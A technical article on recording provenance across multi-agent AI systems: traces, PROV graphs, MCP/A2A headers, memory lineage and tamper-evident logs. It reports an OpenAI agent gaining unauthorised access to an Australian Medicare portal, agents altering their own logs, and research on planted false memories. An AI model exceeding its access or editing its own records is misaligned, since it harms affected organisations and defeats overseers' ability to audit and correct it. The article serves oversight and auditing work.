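│   ├── s3  chat                       writes the search query
│   └── s4  execute_tool web_search    returns ten results, including b
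├── s5  invoke_agent Analyst
│   ├── s6  execute_tool load_memory   returns c
│   └── s7  chat                       writes the risk note
└── s8  invoke_agent Buyer
    └── s9  chat                       rejects K
```

The tree records which operation called which. The program called the three agents, and each agent called its own tools and models. But no pointer connects s4, which found the newsletter, with s7, which used it, because they sit in different branches.

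The tree would be the same whether the program gave Buyer only the risk note or also gave it Scout's ten results, which would have let Buyer read the newsletter directly. The same data flow can also produce different trees. If Buyer called Analyst as a tool and Analyst called Scout, Scout's spans would sit inside Analyst's and Analyst's inside Buyer's, even if the same text passed between them.

PROV statements describe the data flow directly. The statements below name each activity by its span identifier. A complete file would also declare each item, for example with `entity(b)` and `activity(s7)`.

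```
wasGeneratedBy(results, s4)
hadMember(results, b)
used(s6, c)
used(s7, b)
used(s7, c)
wasGeneratedBy(note, s7)
wasAttributedTo(note, analyst)

used(s9, note)
used(s9, rule)
wasGeneratedBy(rejection, s9)
wasAssociatedWith(s9, buyer, rule)
wasAttributedTo(rejection, buyer)
actedOnBehalfOf(buyer, manufacturer)

wasAttributedTo(a, newspaper)
wasDerivedFrom(b, a, [ex:origin="inferred"])
wasDerivedFrom(c, a, [ex:origin="inferred"])
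```

An investigator can follow these statements back from the rejection to *a*. The wasAssociatedWith statement records that Buyer carried out s9 and that the purchasing rule was its plan, PROV's term for the steps an agent intends to follow. The rule is also an entity, so if the manufacturer later changes it, the record can still identify the version that Buyer applied. The actedOnBehalfOf statement means that the manufacturer keeps some responsibility for what Buyer did.

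The last two lines use an extra attribute, which PROV allows, to mark them as inferred rather than logged.

To write the used statements, the software needs an identifier for every piece of content, and it has to put that identifier on the span that produced the content and on every span that received it. The conventions provide some of these identifiers. A retrieval span can list the identifiers of the documents it found, and a tool call has an identifier that can match the tool's span to the model's request. Neither shows that the harness copied the newsletter into Analyst's prompt. To record that, a developer can add an attribute to s7 that lists the identifiers of everything in the prompt.

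The harness should add that list after it cuts and arranges the text. If it copies the list from the tool results instead, the record of what the model received will wrongly include passages that the harness had removed, as with the truncated lists that Sehgal and colleagues found.

OpenTelemetry also lets a span link to spans other than its parent. A link from s9 to s7 would be roughly equivalent to wasInformedBy, since it connects two operations without identifying what passed between them. The developer would still need to attach the risk note's identifier.

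### Full text or hashes

Logs of complete prompts grow quickly, because an agent usually sends the model the whole conversation again with each call. If each of *n* calls adds *k* tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, the saved prompts total

*k* + 2*k* + … + *nk* = *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens.

If the full context of every call is logged, a run of 50 calls that each add 2,000 tokens would produce a log of 2.55 million tokens, of which only 100,000 are new. Storing each message, document and tool result once, and saving a list of identifiers for each call, avoids the repetition.

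A hash, a short code computed from the content, can serve as the identifier. Identical texts always have the same hash, and different texts almost certainly have different ones. Scout's and Analyst's software can each compute the newsletter's hash without consulting a shared register, and a match connects the two spans.

Any change to the text, even a deleted space, produces a different hash, so the two versions no longer match. If the harness shortens the newsletter before Analyst reads it, the developer has to record the shortening as an activity that used the full version and generated the shortened one. Hashes also can't show that *b* came from *a*, because the newsletter reworded the article.

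Some operators may want to keep only the hashes, which take up little space and do not expose the text directly. An investigator could then confirm that a given copy of the newsletter is the one Analyst read, but could not reconstruct the text from the hash. If the publisher has since deleted the page, nobody can check what it said about K's factory or rerun Analyst's step with the original input.

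Keeping the full text makes those checks possible, but the operator then has to control who can read it and decide how long to keep it. OpenTelemetry lets operators install a hook, which is their own code that receives the text before the instrumentation saves it and may change it, for example to remove personal data. The saved text may then differ from what the model read. Operators can detect the difference if the hash is computed before the hook changes the text, but they can't recover the missing words from the hash.

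A compromise is to put hashes on the spans and keep the text in a separate store with its own access rules and deletion dates. After the text is deleted, the graph can still show that two agents used the same document, but an investigator can no longer judge whether the document supported the claim. Protecting the hashes and the text from alteration takes further measures.

### Sampling

Operators often save space by keeping the traces of only some runs. A sample is enough to estimate how long a search usually takes, but it may not include the run that rejected K. If the manufacturer keeps a random 10% of traces, it will lose the traces of about nine in ten rejections.

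The chance of a complete record falls further when an explanation spans several runs. K's explanation needs this week's run and last quarter's, in which Analyst wrote the memory note *c*. If the operator keeps each run with probability *r*, independently of the others, an explanation that needs *m* runs is complete with probability *r*^*m*. If *r* is 10%, the operator keeps both of K's runs 1% of the time.

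Choosing which runs to keep by their importance is difficult at the start, when nobody knows how they will end. OpenTelemetry lists the attributes that instrumentation should supply when an agent-creation span begins, because they can affect the decision to keep it. They include the operation, the provider and the model, but none of these indicates whether Buyer will reject a supplier. An operator could instead wait until runs finish and keep every one that ended in a rejection. That would save this week's trace but not last quarter's, because that run produced only a routine memory note and nothing marked it as worth keeping.

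An operator can instead sample the detailed spans and keep a small lineage record for every run. The record needs only identifiers, hashes and relations, like the 16 statements above. OpenTelemetry's hook is suitable for recording these for model calls, since the instrumentation should run the hook even when it drops the span. Tool calls and memory reads would need similar code. The operator has to keep the lineage records for at least as long as agents may reuse the notes and documents.

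### Framework or tool gateway

The recording code can sit in the agent framework (the library that runs the agents) or in a tool gateway (a server that their tool calls pass through). Code in the framework has access to the finished prompt, so it can record which memory notes the harness loaded and what it cut. However, each framework needs its own version, and in May 2026 Greptime described the instrumentation for two popular frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI, as still in progress. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to write spans by hand for tool calls that automatic instrumentation doesn't cover, and any call they overlook leaves a gap that is hard to notice later.

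A gateway covers every agent that sends tool calls through it, including agents from different frameworks, and one team can maintain it. It records what a tool returned but not what reached the model. In K's case, a gateway could log the search that found the newsletter, but its log would not show whether Analyst's harness had passed the newsletter to the model. If Analyst loads the note *c* from a local file, the gateway never handles it. The log would then contain only one of the two reports that the decision required, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that Buyer had broken its rule.

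Using both locations closes many of these gaps but can produce two spans for one tool call. To avoid this, OpenTelemetry's MCP conventions have the MCP instrumentation add its details to an existing tool span when it detects one, as Greptime explains. The client and server must also pass on the same trace identifier for their spans to join into one tree, and this is harder to arrange when another company runs the server.

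The search tool drops K's delivery record, *d*, before the framework or the gateway can log it, so the developer has to log the full ranking inside the search tool.

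## Passing lineage between protocols and companies

Scout's search tool may run on another company's servers. The manufacturer's record then ends where Scout's request leaves, and the search company's record begins where the request arrives. To join the two records, both companies have to save a common identifier.

### How a trace identifier travels

W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) defines a header called `traceparent` that software adds to a web request. Scout's might be:

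```
00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

The four fields are the format version, the identifier of the whole trace, the identifier of the calling span and a set of flags.

1. Scout's software creates the trace identifier when the run starts. When Scout searches, the software puts the search span's identifier in the third field. The final `01` means that Scout's side may have recorded the call.
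2. The search company's server checks the format. If the header is valid, the server gives its own span the same trace identifier and saves `00f067aa0ba902b7` as that span's parent. If the header is missing or malformed, the server starts a new trace.
3. When the server calls another service, such as a document index, it sends the same trace identifier with its own span's identifier in the third field.

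The spans stay with the search company rather than travelling in the header, so the manufacturer has an identifier to quote when it asks for them, but no right to see them. The search company may not have saved them at all, because W3C treats the recording flag as a recommendation, which a busy service can ignore.

The trace stops if a service doesn't forward the `traceparent` header. W3C requires forwarding, but only from services that follow the standard. If the search company's server ignores the header, the index starts a new trace.

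A gateway between two services can also remove the header by accident. The developers of kagent, an open-source system for running agents on Kubernetes, found that their controller unpacked each incoming request, discarded its headers and sent only the contents to the next agent.

Some partners start a new trace on purpose because an outside service could use a shared identifier to work out which requests belong together and guess who sent them. Attackers could also forge identifiers that collide with real ones, or mark every request for recording and run up the partner's tracing bill. W3C permits restarts for these reasons but asks companies to keep them rare. A partner that restarts a trace can keep the connection in its own records by saving the incoming identifier as a link on its first span.

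Scout's record looks the same in all three cases, because the request left with an identifier and a result came back. The result doesn't have to include confirmation that the other side continued the trace.

### The newsletter arrives without a history

Even if every service forwarded the header, the trace would not connect the newsletter *b* to the article *a*, because trace context travels with requests and not with published documents. The other company's agent read *a* and wrote *b* in one run, and the trace of that run ended when the newsletter went online. Scout's search belongs to a later trace with a different identifier.

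Scout receives a title, a web address, the text and perhaps a date. It doesn't learn that an agent wrote the newsletter or that the fire report came from a single article. The manufacturer's graph therefore gets a node for *b* with no sources linked to it, which looks the same as a node for original reporting.

### What MCP and A2A carry

Agents usually reach outside tools through MCP and outside agents through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). The table compares the MCP specification of 28 July 2026 with version 1.0 of A2A.

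| Information | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Trace context | Optional | Recommended in guidance for companies |
| Identifier of the work | Request identifier required; longer tasks use an optional extension | Task identifier and context identifier |
| Who is calling | Client's name and version, recommended but unverified | Credentials, by the method that the remote agent's card gives |
| Who answered | Server's name and version, recommended but unverified | The remote agent's card, which may be unsigned |
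| Sources of a result | No field | No field |

Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) reserves the name `traceparent` in a metadata field that can accompany any request. A client may omit it, but any value it includes must follow W3C's format. Some software already used the name, and reserving it was meant to prevent people from adopting variants that break traces.

The July revision also makes trace context more important because it removes sessions, a change that Model Context Protocol (2026) lists as major. Previously, a server could give a client a session identifier and use it to group that client's calls in its log. Requests are now independent, and their identifiers can't link them because a client may reuse one after receiving the answer. Without a trace identifier, the search company can't tell from the protocol whether two searches came from the same run.

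Two other rules affect what a server's log shows. If a connection breaks before the answer arrives, the client has to repeat the request under a new identifier, so one search may appear twice. A server can also let shared caches keep a document that a client has read. When another client gets the document from the cache, the original server has no record of that read.

The name and version in a Model Context Protocol (MCP) message describe the client software, but the sender can write anything there. MCP warns developers not to base security decisions on them. For connections over HTTP, it recommends a separate authorization system, which can tie a request to an account, though several agents may share that account.

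Model Context Protocol defines optional notes on the content of a result, which give its intended audience, priority and date of last modification. A tool can also return links to documents that its server can read, but a link does not mean that the result came from that document.

### Agents that keep their workings private

A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is designed to let agents cooperate without access to each other's internal state, memory or tools. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, the calling agent instead gets a card describing the remote agent, a task identifier, the states that the task passes through and the finished product.

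If Scout had asked the newsletter company's agent directly about K, the task would have moved from "working" to "completed" and produced a statement that K had a fire. The manufacturer could list its past tasks with that agent, using a function added in version 1.0, but the list would not show that the agent had read only one article.

This privacy protects the company's prompts, its choice of model and anything its agent remembers about other customers. The company can also change its tools without asking its clients. But the manufacturer can't check the answer or rerun the step that produced it. Even if the newsletter company's agent had confirmed the fire with the local fire service, A2A would give the company no standard way to show that.

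An agent can keep its workings private and still name its sources. *A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025) explains that clients can add requirements for remote agents to support. A manufacturer could use this to require a list of sources with every answer, but a small customer would have little power to insist on one.

### What model providers keep back

The company that runs the model is often a separate business as well. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's intermediate reasoning and withheld the full text. Anthropic began returning summaries with its Claude 4 models in 2025. Both companies have also returned encrypted reasoning that a customer can send back with the next call, so the customer's log can contain an input that nobody there can read.

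It can be just as unclear which version of a model produced an answer. Customers often request a model by a general name, and the provider may later point that name at a newer version. The provider also decides how specific a model name to return with each answer, and it usually doesn't return its hidden instructions or the settings of the software that served the model. If the manufacturer reran Analyst's step a few months later, it might be testing a different system without knowing it.

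### The Medicare portal

A case in Australia shows what can happen when the two sides of a boundary hold separate records. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching public spending on medicines as part of an internal test, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The government learned of the access on 10 September, 12 weeks later.

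Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delay from emails tabled in the Australian parliament. It dates the access to the early morning of 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

OpenAI held the record of the agent's run but did not notice the incident until it reviewed billions of past runs. Its security team had documented the case by 12 August. It spent four more weeks on what it called validating and investigating the facts. In its email, OpenAI said that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and obtained a list of files. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or passwords.

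Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, had server logs but had not noticed the access. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours after it arrived. On 15 September they confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline. Three days later they were still checking the logs to confirm that the agent had done no more than OpenAI reported. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

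The agency therefore depended on OpenAI to trace the activity on its server to a particular agent and task, and OpenAI had no fixed deadline for doing so. The company said the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now notifies affected organisations before it fully understands an incident, and KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that it alerted the state of New South Wales to a later case within 48 hours. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting, which both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome.

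Finding such cases afterwards is expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to have models search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, and it has notified more than 100 organisations. An index of which run contacted which outside system would shorten the search when an outside organisation asks about a particular time and address, though it would not identify misconduct.

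### Identifying the agent

An article in Infosecurity Magazine argues that every agent should have a unique identity, a named owner, an approval record and its own credentials. Shared accounts and borrowed user credentials make it hard to tell who acted. If the Medicare agent's requests had carried such an identity, any agency staff who noticed them would have known whom to contact. But an agent that is working around restrictions can't be relied on to identify itself, so a gateway outside its control would have to add the identifier.

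Identifying the person behind an agent raises a privacy problem. A Kubernetes proposal for agent networks would use W3C Baggage, a companion header that services can forward with each request, to pass along the identifier of the user who delegated authority to the agent. Unless a gateway removes the header at the company's edge, outside services would receive the identifier of the employee who started the task. W3C forbids personal information in the trace headers themselves.

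### Attaching sources and receipts

The newsletter company could publish a list of sources with the newsletter. If it also offered the newsletter through an MCP server, the list could go in the metadata under a name of the company's choosing:

```
"_meta": {
  "com.example/sources": [
    {"item": "a", "hash": "9f2c...", "relation": "wasDerivedFrom"}
  ]
}
```

In K's case, the newsletter company would have to publish the list, the search company would have to keep it when extracting text from the page, and Scout's harness would have to pass it on with the newsletter. The newsletter company also declares its own sources, so it could leave some out.

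Companies have commercial reasons to refuse to share lineage. If a newsletter names its only source, readers may go straight there, and an agent that draws on private client files can't name them. Publishing only a hash of each source would hide some of this information. The manufacturer could still hash its own saved copy of *a* and find the match, but so could anyone else with a copy of the article.

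A signed receipt addresses a different dispute, over what one company sent another. The search company would compute a hash of its result, add the time and Scout's request identifier, and sign all three with its private key. Scout's software would check the signature with the matching public key and store the receipt with the result. The search company could not then plausibly deny having sent that version of the newsletter, and if the manufacturer altered the text, it would no longer match the signed hash. The receipt would not show whether the newsletter was true.

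Suppliers have a reason to avoid receipts, because a customer could use them in court against the company that signed them. Receipts also reveal who did business with whom and when, even if they contain no text.

### Sharing a trace store

Companies could instead send their spans to a common store. Aion, a software vendor, has published an A2A extension that works this way. The calling agent passes trace context to the remote agent, which forwards it but returns no trace data. Investigators join the records later in a shared logging system.

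This suits teams within one company, who can already see each other's systems. Between companies, it would undo much of the privacy that A2A provides, since spans can reveal which tools an agent used, how often and for how long. If the store also held the text, it would expose prompts and customer data. Partners could limit the store to identifiers, hashes and relations, and hand over the rest only in a dispute, but they would have to agree on who runs it and who can search it.

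### Adoption so far

Software makers have made the most progress with trace context. *Add basic OpenTelemetry tracing for client and server requests* (Kludex, 2026) added it to MCP's Python software kit in March 2026, but the kit records no spans until a developer sets up OpenTelemetry. The Ruby kit passes the trace fields through and leaves the rest to developers (Model Context Protocol, *Support W3C Trace Context Propagation via _meta per SEP-414*). In the TypeScript kit, developers have to switch on the July revision themselves (Model Context Protocol, *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*). Two companies could therefore install the latest kits and still have no joined trace.

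Receipts and similar protections are less common. Wang and colleagues labeled each trace in their survey by how well it is protected against modification, and found few works that reported any such protection.

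## Keeping the origin of what agents remember

Lineage can also break inside one company, between two runs of the same agent. An agent with persistent memory saves notes in one run and reads them in later ones. The first run's trace ends soon after the agent saves a note. Unless the note includes a link to its source, the later trace can show only that the agent loaded it.

### How a note loses its source

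*Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes the loop that memory systems such as the widely used Mem0 follow. When new messages arrive, the system searches its store for notes with a similar meaning. It gives those notes and the messages to a language model, which writes new notes that extract facts, update older facts, or summarize. Later searches bring the new notes into other prompts, so the model writes notes based on earlier notes. In one test, 2,795 turns of conversation produced 967 notes. As with any model call, a log of the context doesn't show which parts of it a new note paraphrases.

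Suppose the manufacturer's memory software kept rewriting item *c* in the months before K came up again.

| Operation | What happens to *c* | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Analyst reads article *a* and saves "On 12 March a newspaper reported a fire at K's factory, which may delay deliveries" | The article's address and version, if the software saves only the sentence |
| Merging | The model combines the note with one about a late parcel: "K had a fire and delivers late" | The date, the newspaper and the word "may" |
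| Updating | A later run replaces the text with "K is unreliable" | The fire, which someone could have checked |
| Retrieving | The software puts the sentence in Analyst's context under the heading "Company knowledge" | Any sign that the claim came from outside the company |
| Forgetting | The software deletes its copy of the article, which no agent has opened for months | The text that would show where the claim came from |

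Analyst's risk note would then cite the newsletter and the company's own records, and Buyer would count two reports.

Forgetting often removes the source of a claim before the claim itself. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), most systems forget by decay, lowering the ranking of notes that agents seldom use. A short sentence about K matches many questions, while the long article behind it matches few, so decay would tend to hide the article and keep the sentence.

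### What memory systems store

In their survey, Wang and colleagues recommend that each note carry the type of source, the time, the agent that wrote it, the supporting evidence, the operation that produced it, a confidence level and a history of changes. Their comparison of existing systems rates how well each one handles writing, retrieval, conflicts, outdated notes and checks against evidence, but doesn't cover the recommended fields individually. Mem0, MemGPT and A-MEM have explicit mechanisms for writing and retrieval, but none of the seven memory systems fully handles conflicts, outdated notes or checks against evidence. The tools that do better on conflicts and checks are security systems that monitor a run from outside, and the information they gather about a note doesn't last beyond the session.

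*Agent Zero Memory* (2026) compares several other systems and describes what each keeps about its sources.

| System | Link to the source | What happens when information changes |
|---|---|---|
| Zep | Links to the stored episodes behind a fact | Marks old relations as invalid |
| Hindsight | A link from each fact to its source | The newest version wins |
| Supermemory | The original passage | A model infers links between notes |
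| ByteRover | A record for each entry | Keeps an audit record of operations |

Zep's graph is also "bi-temporal", meaning that it separates when a fact held from when the system learned it. Recording source versions is less common. Of the memory formats that *MemShift* (2026) compared, only MIF can record which version of a document a note came from. The field is optional, and MIF has no rule for what to do when the document changes.

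Some research designs also label how much an agent may rely on a note. *Agent Zero Memory* gives each derived item a confidence value and keeps inferences apart from facts tied to a source. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) separates source evidence from claims an agent may treat as fact. Its system outperformed existing systems on two memory benchmarks, but writing separate types of notes took extra computation.

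### Measuring what survives

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested whether notes preserve the status of their sources. They built 350 pairs of customer-service histories. In each pair, the user stated a claim directly in one history, while in the other the same claim came only from a source that lacked the user's authority, such as a tool result, an outside report or the assistant's own suggestion. Seven models turned the histories into notes under seven sets of instructions, five of them adapted from existing memory software. Another model then judged whether each note gave the claim more authority than its source justified.

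This error occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions. The exception avoided it only because it saved none of the claims from the weaker sources. Across all combinations, the models gave 17.8% of those claims too much authority, kept the proper status of 8.2%, and left out the other 74.0%. So about two-thirds of the claims the models saved had lost their proper status. When the researchers required the models to save the claim, the share with too much authority rose to 55.8%. When they also told the models to preserve the speaker and any uncertainty, it fell to 9.9%.

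The loss affected later actions. Zhan and colleagues gave agents a note and a task that depended on it. When the note did not mention its source, the agents took the action in 50.3% of cases where the source did not permit it and 49.4% of cases where it did, so they were not distinguishing between the two. Naming the source in the note's text lowered the rate of unauthorised actions only to 40.5%. A separate label stating what the note could authorise lowered it to 5.8%, or 2.7% when the text also named the source. In a complete pipeline, labels predicted by a model cut unauthorised actions from 59 in 350 cases to none, and the number of permitted tasks completed hardly changed. The experiment used adapted instructions in a shared set-up, so the rates may differ in the actual products.

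In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) took 400 notes that models had written from two collections of long conversations and checked each against the passages it cited. The citations were insufficient for 42.5% of the notes in one collection and 51.0% in the other. Adding up to 12 earlier passages from the same history was enough to support about 60% of those notes, so many of them were sound but had incomplete citations. About a fifth of all the notes remained unsupported. One of these turned a woman's hope of founding a sports academy into a statement that she was building it.

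Liu and Zhao also followed notes through repeated rewriting. After the first extraction, 8.4% of the notes written by the model Gemma misstated when something happened, and by the fourth round 69.7% did. The share that misstated whether an event was planned, uncertain or real rose from 15.8% to 78.1%. With another model, Qwen, both shares passed 90%. Liu and Zhao call these trends descriptive, because the writers' settings and the number of cited passages also changed between rounds. Models supplied most of the verdicts, although people who reviewed a sample of verdicts agreed with 96% of those they checked.

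### Withdrawn sources and planted falsehoods

If the newspaper retracts *a* and the manufacturer deletes its copy, "K is unreliable" stays in memory. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in six memory systems, including Mem0, Zep and A-MEM. They deleted or corrected a source, or changed a tool that agents relied on, and then checked everything made from it. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items were still available to agents, and more than 92% of later actions used invalid information.

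Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, showed that the surviving text can reveal the deleted source. They gave an agent a secret code, let the memory software build a summary, deleted the original message and asked for the code. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, returned it in about two-thirds of cases, while agents that had never seen the code never produced it. The summaries copied the original text word for word, which makes recovery easy. However, three models also rebuilt 62% to 99% of codes when memory held only the parts of each code and the rule for combining them.

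The same persistence helps someone who plants a false statement in an agent's memory. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a case in which three planted notes expressed one wrong conclusion as an observation, a derived fact and a short answer. One repair method deleted all three, but the agent still gave the wrong answer. Other methods also deleted useful notes, and the agent gave a different wrong answer. Methods that also reran the affected steps recovered the correct answer.

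Deletion can be enough in simpler cases. *MemPoison* (2026) deleted a planted record and repeated the search, and over 90% of the affected answers returned to normal. The results are compatible if deletion works when only one record contains the falsehood and fails when other notes or earlier steps repeat it.

Provenance also helps an operator find what to delete. *memorywire* (2026) proposes a format for memory operations and compares ways of cleaning a memory store planted with 30 false or harmful entries. Using the recorded origin of each entry worked best. Software that scanned the text for suspicious content scored 0.036 out of 1, close to the score for doing nothing. It looked for hidden commands and leaked secrets, so it missed plausible false facts. The format's developers designed the test themselves, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

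### Storing a pointer with every note

The first remedy is to save each note with its source's identifier, version and date, the agent that wrote the note, and the note's status. This takes little space. Hou and colleagues, for example, store the position and length of a source passage instead of copying it.

Getting the pointers right takes more work. Liu and Zhao's results suggest that a model asked to name its sources will often leave some out, so the software should also log everything in the model's context when it wrote the note. Checking each note more strictly before saving it can lead models to reject valid notes. When Liu and Zhao asked models to verify four additional details, all of them true, Llama's acceptance of valid notes fell from 97.4% to 35.5% and Gemma's from 93.3% to 2.6%, while Qwen's hardly changed.

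A pointer is also of little use if the original is gone. In *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent could correct an earlier conclusion because the system had kept the visual record it was based on as well as the written description. Keeping originals takes storage, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that some operators can't lawfully or safely keep complete records. It adds that text compressed by a model can't replace the original.

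### Keeping every source in a merge

When software merges two notes, the new note should list the sources of both. *From Lossy to Verified* (2026) applies this rule whenever new evidence updates an existing note. Combining the sources takes almost no computation, but each later stage has to preserve the combined list. The developers of altk-evolve, a memory tool, found that their merging code rebuilt each note's record from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped the rest, including the number of supporting records. According to *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), a separate bug counted a source twice when the model repeated that source's number. The tool now compares total support before and after each merge, and a test fails if the figures don't match.

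Like any lineage set, the union doesn't show whether the note needs all of its sources or only one. *Stashbird* (2026) keeps a set of supporting episodes for each fact, removes any episode that a user withdraws, and keeps the fact while at least one episode remains. This works if each episode supports the whole fact. But the merged note "K had a fire and delivers late" takes the fire from the article and the lateness from the parcel. If the manufacturer withdrew the article, the parcel would remain in the set, so the software would keep the whole sentence, including the fire. Separate pointers for each claim would prevent this but would require more work when writing the note.

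The opposite rule, which treats a note as suspect when any of its sources fails, becomes expensive as notes absorb more sources. If a summary has *n* sources and each has an independent chance *p* of withdrawal, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With 30 sources and a 2% chance for each, that is about 45%.

### Marking notes invalid

Once the links exist, software can follow them from a withdrawn source to the notes that depend on it. The idea goes back to the truth maintenance systems of the 1970s, which recorded the reasons for each conclusion and withdrew it when those reasons failed. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply the idea to agent memory with four states: active, needs verification, historical only and superseded. Under their rules, a correction from the newspaper would make Analyst's record of the article superseded. A note based on that record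 would need verification, and a decision that used the note would become historical only. A similar note about a strike at K would stay active, because no link connects it to the article.

The old text remains available for questions about the past. A method that instead had a model rewrite outdated notes in place answered only 42% of such questions correctly. *PACMI* answered 99% of all 300 test questions correctly, against 90% for the best competing method. Most of the gain came from a check for questions that assumed an outdated fact. Removing the step that marks a note invalid when something it depends on becomes invalid raised errors from 3 to 11, which could be due to chance. Each case had only six earlier notes, so the model usually saw the correction anyway.

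*PACMI* made 400 extra model calls over 100 updates and 300 questions, while the competing methods that also process updates made 100. The test supplied the correct dependency graph, which a real memory system would have to build.

Deleting affected notes instead of marking them can destroy unrelated information. *MemCut* (2026) deleted a statement of a fact but left other evidence from which a reader could work it out. Successful recovery fell by an average of 15 percentage points for facts that combined several values, and by at most 3 for other kinds of fact. One cause was that deletion along the lineage also removed summaries that contained the statement alongside other values.

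### Rebuilding what came from the source

The last remedy is to rewrite the affected notes from the sources that remain. Zhao and colleagues' software first withdraws every affected item so that no agent can use it during the repair. The software then rebuilds items from valid material and restores only those that pass a check. If a skill depends on a summary, the software has to rebuild the summary first.

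Rebuilding everything can be costly, so the software chooses which items to repair. Each item *i* has a value *w*ᵢ and a repair cost *c*ᵢ, and *x*ᵢ is 1 if the software repairs it and 0 if it doesn't. The software maximises

Σ (*w*ᵢ − λ*c*ᵢ)*x*ᵢ,

where λ sets how heavily cost counts, subject to *x*ᵢ ≤ *x*ⱼ whenever item *i* needs a repaired item *j*. An efficient graph algorithm finds the exact solution. In the tests, this recovered at least 91% of what a full repair recovered, for 57% to 76% of the cost.

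Even a full repair restored fewer than half of the items it considered. After deletions in MemoryArena, a benchmark of long tasks that depend on memory, it restored only 5.5%, mostly because the items needed the deleted source. Zhao and colleagues assumed a complete record of which item came from which, as did Saleh and colleagues, who found that no secrets remained after they rebuilt summaries. If the record doesn't link *c* to *a*, neither method will find *c*.

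An option that takes less work is to remove the summary without replacing it. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) found that rewriting the summary, deleting it or putting a redaction marker in its place all stopped the deleted information from resurfacing. In tests of the summaries, deleting only the original record was statistically no different from deleting nothing.

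Rebuilding the memory about K would leave "One parcel from K arrived late". The manufacturer would still have to reopen Buyer's decision, because repairing the memory doesn't undo an action an agent has already taken.

### What a summary can leave out

Summaries have to leave out some detail. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes systems as alternating between storing so much that agents are overwhelmed by noise and compressing so much that they lose rare but vital facts. Neither storing more text nor summarising more necessarily helps an agent. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.4 could solve all 19 puzzles in a set without any memory, but its accuracy fell sharply when it relied on notes it had repeatedly rewritten.

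The software can store identifiers, versions and hashes in fields that the model never reads, so much of the origin can stay out of the summary. The model still needs a few words about the status of a claim, as Zhan and colleagues' results with labels show. "One press report of a fire at K, March, unconfirmed" is longer than "K is unreliable", but it lets Buyer see what kind of evidence it has. An agent can open the full article when a decision depends on the claim, which requires an extra search and more text in the context window.

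The harder choice is which qualifications to keep, because the model that writes a note doesn't know what later agents will use it for. The date of a fire may not matter in a list of suppliers but may be decisive when Buyer considers an order six months later. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) warns that consolidation tends to smooth away unusual events. A single mistaken report is easy to lose this way once it is merged into a general statement about K.

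## Storing records so that they can be trusted

A link from a note to its source helps only if the linked record is unchanged since the software wrote it. Investigators in 2026 found that agents with write access to their own logs had altered them. The operator, here the manufacturer, can usually edit its stored traces, and so can a vendor that hosts them.

Suppose K sues the manufacturer over the rejection. The manufacturer would look better if its log showed that Analyst had read the delivery record *d* and weighed it against the two reports. In an ordinary log, the company could add this by editing one line, and nobody outside the company could detect the change.

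As described, the agent-tracing systems that Wang and colleagues reviewed write to a log that the operator could edit, shorten or reorder, and the descriptions mention no protection against such changes. This is adequate for developers debugging their own agents but not for an outside auditor. A system could have protection that its description leaves out, but Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, had a language model read the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. A model from another vendor agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and gave the remaining framework partial credit, though no human annotator checked this question.

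### A hash chain in three entries

In a hash chain, each entry's hash is computed from the entry's own text and the previous entry's hash. Here is a chain for K's rejection, with invented and shortened hashes. H is the hash function, and `0000` is a fixed starting value.

```
entry 1   Scout's search returned b              7a1e = H(0000, entry 1)
entry 2   Analyst wrote the note from b and c    c402 = H(7a1e, entry 2)
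entry 3   Buyer rejected K                       58bd = H(c402, entry 3)
```

1. To check the log, an auditor recomputes each hash in order and compares it with the stored one.
2. If someone has changed entry 2 to say "from *b*, *c* and *d*", its hash comes out as, say, 19f6 instead of c402.
3. If the editor also replaced c402 with 19f6, entry 3 fails, because its stored hash depends on c402.
4. If the editor recomputed entry 3's hash too, the whole chain passes, but it no longer ends in 58bd.

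The editor can recompute the chain without a secret because the hash function is public, and a computer can do this quickly even for a long chain. Only someone who saved the last hash, called the head, before the edit can therefore detect it. Deleting entry 3 is even easier, because the first two entries still form a valid chain. An auditor who has saved the number of entries as well as the head can detect the deletion too.

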